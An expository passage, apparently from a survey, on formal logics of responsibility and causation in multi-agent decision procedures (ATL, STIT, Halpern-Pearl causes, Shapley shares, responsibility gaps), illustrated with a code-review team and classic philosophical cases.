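To embed ATL in STIT, Broersen and colleagues first unfold the model into a tree, so that different joint actions never lead to the same state. Under Rule 2, the single harm state becomes three, one for each pair of votes that ships a risky change. H saw to the harm in two of them, but not in the third, where H voted to block. Every ATL formula has the same truth value in all three states, because an ATL formula's truth depends only on a state's labels and on what can follow it, and these are the same in each. So no ATL formula can mean "H saw to this harm", even if the model has a separate state for each case.

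This is because ATL quantifies over strategies but, as *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) points out, has no symbols for particular strategies or plays, and because its temporal operators cover only the present and the future.

*CTL.STIT* shows that the first gap also matters outside questions of blame. An engineer may want to check that if agent 1 keeps a communication channel running, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement. ATL can express only the second half of this statement. In the ATL model checker Mocha, the engineer can build agent 1's behaviour into the model but cannot state it as a condition in the formula.

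Broersen also argues that ability in ATL is highly idealised. By its standard, most people cannot open a door, because somebody might be holding it shut from the other side. When we say that a person can open a door, we usually mean that they can if other people behave normally. Many claims about prevention rely on the same assumption, such as "R could have stopped the release" when an administrator had the power to override R but never used it.

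Nested ATL formulas also have a problem with memory. In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici point out that even when agents remember everything, a strategy inside a nested operator ignores what happened earlier. In the earlier example, H reads the change and votes one step later on a screen with only two buttons. H can use what it read if a single operator covers both steps. But if the vote falls under a nested operator, the inner strategy starts at the vote without that memory, so "H will know how to vote correctly" may be false even though H has just read the change.

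### Repairs

**Recording actions in the states.** The cheapest repair changes the model and leaves the language alone. Suppose each end state has labels for the votes that led to it, such as "H approved". At the review, one can then check

$$\langle\langle\varnothing\rangle\rangle\bigcirc(\text{H approved} \rightarrow \text{harm})$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty coalition, so the formula means that the implication holds at the next state whatever anyone does. It is true under Rule 2 and false under Rule 1. The log shows that H did approve, and together these two facts establish that H's vote guaranteed the harm. For prevention with others fixed, one checks whether some next state has the labels "R approved" and "no harm". The model needs more states, and the investigator still has to take the actual votes from the log, but even coalition logic is enough to write both formulas.

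**Named actions and "yesterday".** Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, define a logic in which an entire verdict fits into one formula, true or false at the harm itself. The formula $[\delta_G]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after $G$ performs the joint action $\delta_G$, whatever the others do. $Y\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ was true one step ago, and $E_G\varphi$ that every member of $G$ knows $\varphi$. Responsibility is then

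$$\varphi \;\wedge\; Y\exists\delta_G\, E_G[\delta_G]\neg\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg\exists J \subset G\;\, Y\exists\delta_J\, E_J[\delta_J]\neg\varphi$$

where $J$ ranges over the smaller non-empty groups. The outcome occurred, one step ago $G$ had a joint action that every member knew would prevent it, and no smaller group had one. Because the action has a name, the quantifier can come before the knowledge operator, which is what the case of the robber required.

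Gladyshev and colleagues chose "everybody knows" because they consider pooled knowledge too weak to justify blame and common knowledge too strong. Their choice avoids blaming R and H as a pair when R's findings go to a dashboard that nobody reads.

The requirement can also be too strict. Suppose that under Rule 2 only R can recognise risk, and that a failure is either a harm or a missed safe change. When a risky change arrives, both reviewers need to block it, but only R knows this. If both approve it, no group is responsible for the failure under the formula, even though R knew the change was risky.

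The models have to be trees, so that each state has only one past. To express a chance two steps earlier, one nests the operators, as in $YY\exists\delta_G E_G[\delta_G]\exists\delta'_G E_G[\delta'_G]\neg\varphi$. This works for any fixed number of steps, but Gladyshev and colleagues acknowledge that their logic has no operator for "at some point in the past". The language can name an action but cannot express that H performed it, since $[\delta_H]\varphi$ only describes what *would* follow if H did. Seeing-to-it and prevention with others' actions held fixed therefore still require labels that record the votes.

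**Evaluation along a given history.** Naumov and Tao evaluate formulas on a play, which includes everyone's actual action. Jiang and Naumov similarly handle sequential decisions, using formulas without temporal operators. Suppose C acts first, then R votes openly, then H votes. Let $v_R$ and $v_H$ be variables for the two votes, and let the formula $\gamma$ be true when no harm results. R could have prevented the harm if $\exists v_R \forall v_H\,\gamma$ is true, and H could have done so if $\exists v_H\,\gamma$ is true. The variables for earlier agents stay free, and the investigator takes their values from the log.

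Suppose R blocks a risky change under Rule 2 and H then approves the change. A second block would have stopped it, so the formula for H is true and H is responsible for the harm. In a simultaneous vote, H would have failed the test of guaranteed prevention. The method is easy to apply, but it needs a fixed order of moves.

**Strategies in force.** Troquard and Walther study a version of ATL that evaluates formulas relative to the strategies to which agents are currently committed. One operator gives a coalition a new strategy, and another releases agents from theirs. To test whether $G$'s strategy guarantees a harm, one releases everyone else and checks whether the harm still follows on every path. To test whether $G$ could prevent the harm with the others' strategies fixed, one gives only $G$ a new strategy. "Seeing to it" over time is ambiguous in this setting, and Troquard and Walther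 define four versions, which differ in who is still committed to a strategy when one evaluates the result.

**Strategy logic.** *Reasoning about Strategies* (2016) describes a logic that has variables for strategies and assigns them to agents explicitly. Let $c$, $r$ and $h$ be the strategies that C, R and H actually used, and let $(H,z)$ mean that H uses strategy $z$. At the moment of review, the central parts of the three tests for H are:

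$$\text{seeing-to-it:}\quad \forall x \forall y\,(C,x)(R,y)(H,h)\,\Diamond\text{harm}$$

$$\text{guaranteed prevention:}\quad \exists z \forall x \forall y\,(C,x)(R,y)(H,z)\,\Box\neg\text{harm}$$

$$\text{others fixed:}\quad \exists z\,(C,c)(R,r)(H,z)\,\Box\neg\text{harm}$$

This probably shows most clearly how the tests are related, since they differ mainly in whose strategy varies. However, strategy logic takes far more computation to check than ATL, and the first and third formulas require the actual strategies, which can be only partly recovered from logs. Labels and a "yesterday" operator seem better for a short incident with a known number of steps.

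### Intention, care and cost

None of these repairs adds intention. Broersen and colleagues note that Belnap meant STIT to apply even to processes that choose at random, and that ATL also ignores mental states. An agent that ships a flaw to sabotage a product and one that ships it by mistake have the same options and make the same choice, so the logics treat them alike. Distinguishing them requires an intention operator, like the one Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add to STIT.

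Negligence is a failure to take the care that some standard requires, so a logic must be able to express duties in order to express negligence. Rong and Ding add an operator $O_i$ to temporal STIT by marking some of each agent's possible actions as allowed. $O_i\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ holds whenever $i$ takes an allowed action. If H should have read the test results before voting and did not, then $O_H[H]\text{read} \wedge \neg[H]\text{read}$ was true at the time.

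The same language can express how one agent changes another's duties. The formula $\Diamond[C]X\,O_H[H]\text{reviewed}$ means that C can act so that H will next have a duty to review something, for example by submitting a change. The formula includes $X$ because, in this logic, nobody can alter what an agent ought to do at the present moment. But the logic does not determine which actions are allowed. If H's contract is vague about reading test results, the modeller has to decide, before running the checker, whether H was negligent.

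The basic logics also treat all preventive actions alike, however much sacrifice they require. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a self-driving car that can keep its speed, speed up or stop in a car park. If it keeps its speed and has an accident, the usual definition makes it responsible, because it could have stopped. By that standard, anyone who drives is responsible for accidents that staying parked would have prevented. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* deals with this by including the sacrifice that prevention would have required. A modeller could instead leave out actions that require an unreasonable sacrifice, but this would hide the judgment about what is reasonable in the list of actions, where a reader of the verdict is unlikely to look for it.

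## Redundant and pre-empted causes

Seeing-to-it responsibility depends on what a choice guaranteed, and the prevention tests depend on what a different choice would have avoided. Neither establishes which actions produced the harm, which is what people usually mean by its cause. Research on *actual causation* tries to define cause in this sense for particular cases. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (Karimian, 2025) contrasts a claim about actual causation, that a particular accident caused John's paralysis, with the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer.

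### Where the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test works well under Rule 1, where both reviewers must approve. The absence of any one of C's risky change, R's approval and H's approval would have prevented the harm, so all three are causes.

The but-for test fails under Rule 2, where either approval is enough. Neither reviewer could have stopped the harm alone, so neither approval is a but-for cause, even though both reviewers approved the harmful change. This is *over-determination*, in which two contributions occur at once and each would have been sufficient.

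The but-for test also fails in cases of *pre-emption*, where one contribution takes effect first and prevents another from having any effect. Suppose that under Rule 2 a change ships as soon as anyone approves it. R approves a risky change at noon, it ships, and H approves it an hour later. R's approval shipped the change, but it is not a but-for cause, because H's approval would have shipped the change if R had blocked it. H's approval is not a but-for cause either, since the change had already shipped. The test therefore does not distinguish the approval that shipped the change from the one that came too late to matter.

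### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes using a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and equations. *Exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables get theirs from the equations. For Rule 2, let $C=1$ mean that the change is risky, and let $R=1$ and $H=1$ mean that each reviewer approves. Then

$$\text{Harm} := C \wedge (R \vee H)$$

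An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, ignores that variable's own equation, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

Halpern and Pearl have put forward at least three definitions, revising them as counterexamples appeared. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use the latest, known as the modified definition. Let $X$ be one or more variables and $x$ their actual values. Then $X=x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

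- **AC1:** $X=x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the actual case.
- **AC2:** there are alternative values $x'$ for $X$, and a set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w^*$, such that $\varphi$ would be false if $X$ had the values $x'$ while $W$ kept the values $w^*$. In symbols, $[X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w^*]\neg\varphi$.
- **AC3:** $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

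The variables in $W$, with their actual values, are the *witness*. If AC2 holds with an empty witness, $X=x$ is a but-for cause.

Under Rule 2, R's approval alone fails AC2, because H's approval would still produce the harm. The two approvals together satisfy AC2, because changing both would prevent the harm. The cause is therefore the pair of approvals, and each approval is only part of a cause.

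Such a group can be smaller than the majority needed to win a vote. In an example from Karimian, eleven people vote, six votes are enough to win, and Suzy gets eight. Any three of those eight votes form a cause of her victory, because switching three would have left her with five. Karimian gives the answer as any six, but that is the smallest number of votes needed to elect her, not the smallest number that had to switch for her to lose.

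To handle the late approval, the model needs variables for how the change shipped. Let $S_R$ mean that it shipped on R's approval and $S_H$ that it shipped on H's:

$$S_R := R \qquad S_H := H \wedge \neg S_R \qquad \text{Harm} := C \wedge (S_R \vee S_H)$$

In the actual case, $S_R=1$ and $S_H=0$. The witness is $S_H=0$. If R had blocked the change while $S_H$ stayed at 0, nothing would have shipped, so R's approval is an actual cause by itself. H's approval is not part of any cause. Most people would agree with these verdicts.

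Karimian objects that the witness describes an impossible world, in this case one where R blocks the change, H approves it, and the system ignores H's approval. The objection is fair if we read the witness as an account of what might have happened, but it seems less serious if the witness is only a device for isolating the causal path through R's vote.

A more practical difficulty is that the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out $S_R$ and $S_H$, the late approval has the same equation as the simultaneous vote, and the pair of votes becomes the cause again. Halpern considers this dependence a strength, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. An investigator therefore has to know both who approved and which approval triggered the release.

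### From a causal model to a game

Causal models represent what depends on what, but they are awkward for reasoning about strategies. Kerkhove and colleagues therefore turn a causal model into a concurrent game structure, in four steps:

1. The modeller assigns some of the endogenous variables to agents, one each, and leaves the rest to the environment. The possible values of an agent's variable become its actions.
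2. Agents whose variables depend on other agents' variables act later. Agents at the same level act simultaneously.
3. Each action is an intervention, so it overrides the agent's own equation. The remaining equations then determine which facts are true in the next state.
4. Every combination of actions leads to a new state, which makes the structure a tree.

The example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver keeps going unless there is an obstacle and the driver is paying attention. The detector sends a signal whenever there is an obstacle. The assistant keeps going only if the driver does and the detector sends no signal. The car crashes if there is an obstacle and both the driver and the assistant keep going. In the actual case, there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, but the detector sends its signal, the assistant brakes, and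 the car does not crash. In the game, the driver and the detector move first and the assistant second, which gives thirteen states, eight of them final.

The equations also specify what each agent does after any combination of earlier actions. Kerkhove and colleagues call this specification the *causal strategy profile*. Their main result on but-for causes is that a group's actions were such a cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy that avoids the outcome while everyone else follows the profile. The detector's signal was a but-for cause of the safe result because, if the detector had not sent it, the assistant would have followed its equation and kept going, and the car would have crashed.

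This is prevention with others fixed, in the version that holds the others' *strategies* fixed. If we held the assistant's *action* fixed instead, the assistant would brake even without a signal, and the detector would make no difference. Fixing strategies seems clearly better here, since the detector's whole purpose is to change what the assistant does.

The equivalence holds only if the group is also minimal. Under Rule 1, R and H can avoid the harm together while C acts as before, but their two votes together are not a but-for cause, because changing either one would have been enough. The proof that a strategy implies a cause does not check AC3, the minimality condition.

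For causes that need a witness, the strategy exists in a different game that holds the witness variables at their actual values. In the late-approval case, R could have prevented the harm in a game where H's approval never causes anything to ship. In the real game, R caused the harm but could not have prevented it, even with H's strategy held fixed. Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that this result cannot be used to discover causes, because applying it requires already knowing the witness.

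They also give a version for the original game, which applies when every witness variable belongs to an agent. If $X=x$ is a cause with witness $W$, the agents behind $X$ and $W$ together have a strategy that avoids the outcome. They state this as an equivalence too, but Rule 2 is a counterexample to the converse. R and H can avoid the harm by both blocking the change, yet R's approval is not a cause with H's approval as its witness, because the agents in the witness would have to repeat what they actually did.

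The construction covers only deterministic models without circular dependencies, and each game represents a single setting of the exogenous variables. An investigator who is unsure whether the driver was distracted would have to build two games, one for each possibility.

### Causes among simultaneous moves

Karimian and colleagues find causes by working back through the recorded history. They first find the combination of simultaneous moves that made the outcome true, provided that nothing later reversed it. They then look for earlier combinations that made this one possible or effective. At each stage they replace moves with "wait", a move with no effects, keeping only a minimal set that is still sufficient. The result is one or more *causal chains*.

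In one version of a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. Billy can break it with one throw, but Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two. In one history, Suzy throws once, then she and Billy throw at the same time and the bottle breaks. This history has two chains, one in which Suzy picks up her stones and throws twice, and one in which Billy picks up his stone and throws once. Neither chain includes both final throws, because either was enough to break the bottle. In another history, Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle before Billy throws, so his throw isn't in any chain. This analysis doesn't require a world in which Billy throws perfectly but his stone somehow misses.

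Under Rule 2, the same method gives one chain with C's change and R's approval, and another with C's change and H's approval. Each approval is a cause on its own, whereas under the modified Halpern and Pearl definition the two approvals are a cause only together. When H's approval comes too late, R's is the only approval in a chain.

Doing nothing is never a cause on this account, because "wait" has no effects. If one prison guard loads a gun and another uses it to shoot an inmate, loading the gun is a cause of the death. A doctor's absence may also result in a death, but Karimian and colleagues treat it only as strategic responsibility. Under the Halpern and Pearl definition, an absence can be a cause, because "absent" can be the value of a variable like any other.

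If omissions can't be causes, whether a person counts as a cause can depend on a system's default. Suppose a change ships automatically unless a reviewer blocks it within a day. A reviewer who ignores the change doesn't count as a cause, because they took no action. If the same change needs a click to ship, a reviewer who clicks without reading does count as one. The two reviewers are equally careless, so a company shouldn't treat the first as less accountable.

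Karimian and colleagues combine causation with ability. A group has *causal* responsibility if every member contributed a move to the same complete chain. It has *passive strategic* responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome with the others' strategies fixed. *Combined* responsibility requires both. They use a story about an attempted murder to show that these kinds of responsibility can apply to different groups. Two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison into a drink, and an innocent waiter serves it. A guard could intervene but does not. If the waiter did not serve the drink, the second killer would.

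| Group | Causal | Passive strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| the waiter | yes | no | no |
| the guard | no | yes | no |

So neither causal nor strategic responsibility implies the other. The table looks right, but the waiter escapes combined responsibility for the wrong reason, namely that the second killer has a backup plan. Without that plan, she could have prevented the attempt by not serving the drink, and she would have combined responsibility despite knowing nothing about the poison. Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet model knowledge or intention.

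### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal theorists have their own remedy for over-determination, the NESS test. It counts an action as a cause if the action was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning that it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. In Suzy's election, each of her eight votes counts as a cause because each belongs to some set of six. Under Rule 2, each approval also counts as a cause, because a risky change and one approval are enough for harm.

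The "contributive responsibility" of Parker and colleagues, which they adapt from Braham and van Hees, is the NESS test applied to agents. An agent $i$ bears it for an outcome $\varphi$ that occurred if some coalition $J$ containing $i$ guaranteed the outcome and $J$ without $i$ did not:

$$[J]\varphi \wedge \neg[J \setminus \{i\}]\varphi$$

Parker and colleagues motivate contributive responsibility with an example in which three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man guaranteed the fall on his own, and none could have prevented it by stopping. But each man guaranteed it together with one other, who did not guarantee it alone. So all three bear contributive responsibility.

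They also prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent bears contributive responsibility for it. The actions of the whole team guarantee the outcome. If we remove agents one at a time, the guarantee must disappear at some point, because the empty coalition guarantees only inevitable outcomes. The agent whose removal ends the guarantee bears contributive responsibility.

In the coding team, C, R and H all bear contributive responsibility under both rules. However, if R blocks a risky change under Rule 2 and H approves it, only C and H bear contributive responsibility.

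It does not handle pre-emption, because Parker and colleagues apply it to whole plans. In the history where Suzy breaks the bottle first, Billy's plan to pick up his stone and throw it guaranteed that the bottle would break, whatever Suzy did. Billy therefore bears contributive responsibility, even though the bottle was already broken when his stone arrived. Judging each action at the moment it is taken avoids this, since it is already settled that the bottle breaks when Billy throws.

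The table shows which approvals of a risky change count as causes under four of these tests.

| Case | But-for test | Modified Halpern and Pearl | Contributive, over whole plans | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, both approve | R's and H's | R's and H's | R's and H's | R's and H's |
| Rule 2, both approve at once | neither alone | only the pair | R's and H's | R's and H's |
| Rule 2, H approves after R's approval ships the change | neither alone | R's | R's and H's | R's |

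### Expected results

Baltag, Canavotto and Smets build the but-for and NESS tests into STIT. In one of their examples, Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have stopped her by hitting her arm, stands still with fear. In standard STIT, Alice did not see to Dan's death, because Beth could have prevented it. Their refinement avoids this verdict by letting one type of action *oppose* another, as hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting. An action's *expected results* are those that follow in every case where nothing opposes it, so Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shot.

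They then define three kinds of responsibility for an outcome that occurred and was not already settled. An agent is *potentially* responsible if the outcome was an expected result of its action. It is *strongly* responsible if the action was also a but-for cause, and *plainly* responsible if the action was also a NESS cause. Strong and plain responsibility also require that the agent had another action available.

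Alice is responsible in all three senses. Beth stands still, which passes both the but-for and NESS tests, but she is not responsible in any sense because death is not an expected result of standing still. If Alice and Carl both shoot Dan and either bullet would have killed him, each is responsible in the plain sense but not in the strong sense. The same is true of the two reviewers under Rule 2.

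Rule 1 is harder because the verdict depends on whether blocking a change *opposes* another reviewer's approval of it. If it does, harm is an expected result of approving a risky change, and each reviewer is strongly responsible. If it does not, one approval is not expected to lead to harm, and only the pair is responsible. Baltag, Canavotto and Smets leave such questions to the modeller's common sense. Either answer seems defensible, so anyone using their account should state which one they chose. The account also covers only simultaneous actions in a single step, so it cannot yet assess C's change and the later votes together.

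### Why causation and ability are both needed

A prevention test without causation treats the guard the same as the killers. It also cannot distinguish R from H when H's approval comes too late, since neither alone could have changed the result. But an engineer repairing the release process needs to know that R's approval triggered the release.

A causal test that ignores ability has the opposite defect. Suppose a deployment program ships every approved change and can do nothing else. Its move belongs to every causal chain that ends in the harm, because replacing that move with "wait" would have stopped the release. But the program could not wait, so there is no point in holding it to account. If omissions never count as causes, a causal test also misses the guard and the corresponding reviewer who had a veto but never used it. For safety, the unused veto may be the most useful thing to find,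 since it was a safeguard that existed and failed.

Requiring the same person or group to have both causal responsibility and the ability to prevent the outcome is too strict. When Suzy and Billy break the bottle together, and each would have thrown regardless of what the other did, neither could have saved it alone. The pair could have saved it, but their throws belong to different chains, so the pair has no causal responsibility as a group. Nobody therefore has combined responsibility, even though Suzy and Billy broke the bottle deliberately. Similarly, under Rule 2, C has combined responsibility, but R, H and the pair of R and H do not.

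Under Rule 2, each reviewer's approval was a cause of the harm, although neither reviewer could have prevented it alone. It is better to keep these two findings separate, because a single verdict of "responsible" or "not responsible" would leave out part of this.

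## Dividing responsibility within a group, and cases where no individual bears it

The tests so far identify which agents and groups are responsible for a harm, but not how much responsibility each member bears. A company might need to know this to divide a fine. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the Shapley value to calculate each member's share, and suggest that when the law attaches a penalty to an outcome, the members of the responsible groups could pay in proportion to their shares.

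### The Shapley value

Suppose the agents join a coalition one at a time, in a random order. At some point the coalition becomes able to prevent the harm, and the agent who joined last gets the credit for that order. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit. More generally, it is the agent's average marginal contribution over all orders of joining:

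$$\rho_a = \sum_{J \subseteq Ag \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|J|!\,(n-|J|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup \{a\}) - v(J)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, and $v(J)$ is 1 if $J$ contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $J$ join before $a$.

In the coding team, the groups that could have guaranteed prevention from the start are C, R and H individually under Rule 1, and C alone or R and H together under Rule 2. With three agents there are six orders:

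| Order of joining | Who gets the credit under Rule 1 | Who gets the credit under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C, R, H | C | C |
| C, H, R | C | C |
| R, C, H | R | C |
| H, C, R | H | C |
| R, H, C | R | H |
| H, R, C | H | R |

Under Rule 1, each agent gets one third. Under Rule 2, C gets two thirds and each reviewer gets one sixth.

For the king's death, the four leaders can join in 24 orders. The minimal groups are S with any one of the other three leaders, and N, E and W together. S gets the credit in the 12 orders where S joins second or third. Credit for the other 12 is split equally among N, E and W, so S's share is one half and the others get one sixth each.

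Yazdanpanah and colleagues report the same figures, but their explanation is slightly off. They write that agents with more power, meaning more poison, get larger shares. Yet N, with a 1-gram pill, gets the same share as E and W, with 3-gram pills. A leader's share depends on how often they turn a powerless group into a powerful one by joining it, so a bigger pill affects the share only if it changes which groups are powerful.

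They also show that the shares have three properties associated with fairness. The shares add up to one, agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. They claim a fourth property, that an agent's share for "a murder or a robbery" is the sum of its shares for the murder and for the robbery, but this conflicts with the first. If both crimes occurred and the same person was the only one who could have prevented each, that person would have a share of two. The Shapley value for the sum of two games is the sum of their Shapley values, but the game for "a murder or a robbery" is not the sum of the games for the two crimes.

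The Shapley value is one of several *power indices*. Another, the Banzhaf index, ignores the order of joining and counts the coalitions that gain the power to prevent the harm when an agent joins. Under Rule 2, C gives this power to three coalitions (the empty one, R alone and H alone), and each reviewer gives it to one. Scaled to add up to one, these counts give C a share of three fifths and each reviewer one fifth. These shares differ from the Shapley shares, but the two indices give the same shares for the king's death.

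Baier and co-authors have also used power indices to debug systems. When a run violates a safety requirement, they assign each state of the system a value that is higher the more power the choices available there had to change the outcome. These values show an engineer where a different choice would have mattered, which is often more useful for a repair than a list of culprits.

### Power to prevent is not desert

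One objection is that these shares measure what agents could have done, while blame should depend on what they did. Suppose R blocks a risky change under Rule 2 and H approves it. The groups that could have guaranteed prevention are the same as before, so R still gets one sixth, the same as H, even though R voted correctly.

The problem here is the choice of $v$, since the formula works with any definition of it. If $v(J)$ is 1 when $J$ could have prevented the harm with everyone else's actions fixed, C and H get one half each and R gets nothing. This seems much fairer, but it still gives C, which wrote the flaw, the same share as H, who failed to catch it.

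The shares also depend on how many other people had power. C writes the same code in every case, but with ten reviewers, C's share falls from one third to one eleventh if all must approve, and rises from two thirds to ten elevenths if one approval is enough. A company could therefore reduce a careless developer's share by adding reviewers who have vetoes but never read the code.

Equal shares are more convincing when everyone misused their power. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a traveller with two enemies. The first poisons the water in his canteen, the second later empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Neither enemy alone could have guaranteed his survival, so each gets half the responsibility. Under a causal analysis, the second enemy bears all the responsibility because the poison never took effect, but most people would probably blame the poisoner too.

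So the objection seems right about blame. The shares describe how control over a harm was spread across a team and are a reasonable starting point for dividing a bill among parties who all behaved badly. Degrees of blame would also have to account for what each agent did, knew and was supposed to do.

### Gaps and diffusion

Shares can also hide the fact that no individual could have prevented the harm. When the two drones collide, each gets a share of one half, although neither meets the test of guaranteed prevention. This is a *responsibility gap*, an outcome for which no individual meets the chosen definition of responsibility. The opposite case, in which two or more individuals meet it, is *diffusion* of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov warn that diffusion can lead each agent to blame the others or rely on them to act.

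*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* points out that "responsibility gap" can also refer to cases in which the agent who would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as children do and as many philosophers think AI systems do. The two kinds of gap can combine. On the test of guaranteed prevention, Rule 1 diffuses responsibility for the harm among C, R and H, while under Rule 2 only C is individually responsible. If AI systems cannot bear responsibility, that leaves only H responsible under Rule 1 and nobody under Rule 2. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, at present, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

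### Changing the order of decisions

Making people act in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, can close a gap. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires each team to present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose without coordinating, appear in three different colours, and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap.

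If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men can match her. Both are then responsible for a disqualification, so diffusion of responsibility replaces the gap. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann last, only Ann can guarantee a match, and she alone is responsible, which avoids both the gap and diffusion.

Ordering the decisions does not always close a gap. In the clemency procedure, which requires both the board and the governor to agree, a gap remains if the first to decide refuses. Ordering can never remove diffusion, because a strategy that works against every simultaneous choice also works when the choices come in turn. It can also create diffusion where there was no gap to close. If H sees R block a risky change under Rule 2 and then votes to approve the change, H is responsible as well as C.

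### Gaps about gaps

Shi studies games in which agents move in turn with full information, and asks whether a responsibility gap remains if an agent is responsible for an outcome whenever it either could have guaranteed its prevention or saw to it. In these games, Shi counts an agent as seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last alternative. The last condition alone is too weak. A doctor who ignores a dying patient for six days and cures him on the seventh removes the last chance of death, but did not ensure his survival during the first six days.

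With two agents there is never a responsibility gap, provided the outcome was avoidable. At every point in such a game, either one agent can guarantee the outcome or the other can prevent it. If the agent whose move settled the outcome could guarantee it all along, that agent saw to it. If not, the other agent could have prevented it at some point. Simultaneous moves are the only reason the theorem does not apply to the drones.

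With three agents, there can be a responsibility gap. Shi's example is Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana. In 2014, with the clemency board expected to refuse his petition, legislators introduced a bill to let the governor grant clemency without the board's support. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied clemency, nobody would have been responsible for his staying in prison. The legislature could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not have guaranteed it either. The board would have made the final choice, but it could not have guaranteed from the start that he would stay in prison, because the bill might have passed.

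One can then ask who is responsible for the gap. The legislature could have prevented it by passing the bill, since the governor would then have been responsible for either result. The board could also have prevented it by recommending clemency, which would have left the decision to the governor. In fact, the Montana House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.

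A *second-order* gap occurs when nobody is responsible for a gap, and higher orders are defined the same way. For every order, Shi constructs a game with a gap of that order, but also proves that a game with $k$ possible outcomes has no gaps of order $k-1$ or above. This is because at each order somebody could have prevented at least one of the remaining gaps, so the set of outcomes with a gap shrinks until it is empty.

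This helps find design faults. Suppose a manager chooses Rule 2 over Rule 1, and the company has decided that C cannot bear responsibility. If harm occurs, there is a responsibility gap on the test of guaranteed prevention. The manager could have avoided this gap by choosing Rule 1, which gives each reviewer a veto. But responsibility for a gap is much weaker than responsibility for the harm. The Montana legislature could have ensured that someone was answerable for Beach's imprisonment, but not that he went free. At the third or fourth order, the connection to the harm may be too remote to justify blaming anyone.

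### The price of avoiding both

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* calls an agent a *dictator* at a point in a decision if the agent can then guarantee either a yes or a no. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every possible course of events includes a point where someone is a dictator. For example, a dean who can decide a question or refer it to a committee is a dictator at the start, even if the dean then refers it. The dean is always individually responsible for the result, while the members of a three-person committee that votes by secret ballot never are.

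The main theorem is that, for yes-or-no decisions with full information, a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gaps because the dictator could always have forced the other result. Conversely, if the first agent able to force a result can force only one, say a yes, then the decision can end in a yes without anyone ever having been able to force a no, which leaves a gap.

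The theorem requires a responsible individual for *every* outcome, including good ones, which is demanding. To launch American Minuteman missiles, for example, the president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible. If the president refuses, there is a responsibility gap, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. Few people would want to redesign the procedure to close that gap. The theorem also fails with three options, because an agent may be able to rule out any one of them but not to impose any.

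Avoiding diffusion is similarly restrictive. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that if agents act in turn with full information, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start. However, a procedure with a dictator from the start can still have diffusion. In a simplified model of the US Constitution, Congress is such a dictator because it can block any bill or pass it over a veto. If Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

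Jiang and Naumov count only harmful outcomes and conclude that many non-trivial procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion. This result is limited, though, because their lemmas imply that in any such procedure, every course of events reaches a point where either harm has become impossible or a single agent (Ann, in the salsa example) decides whether it occurs.

These results on diffusion assume that agents act in turn. Secret votes make it possible to avoid diffusion without a dictator, but a majority vote among three or more people does so by making no voter individually responsible. By these formal criteria, Rule 2 with simultaneous votes does better, because C alone is individually responsible for every harm and C cannot force a harm. But Rule 2 is less safe, because one mistaken approval is enough to ship a risky change. Rule 1 spreads responsibility over three agents and lets each of them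 stop the harm. For a dangerous decision, a company should accept that overlap rather than give up a veto to make it clearer who was responsible.

### Requirements that cannot all be met

One way to look for a better method of assigning responsibility is to list the properties it should have and search for a formula that satisfies them all. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) tried this in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* for measures based on how much a decision raises the probability of harm. They give each group member's decision a contribution between 0 and 1, then combine the contributions into a figure for the group. Unlike the Shapley value, this method does not divide a fixed total.

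They found that some requirements setting a minimum for a member's contribution are incompatible with others setting a maximum. They therefore propose two measures, one that respects the minimums and one that respects the maximums, each meeting as many of the requirements as possible.

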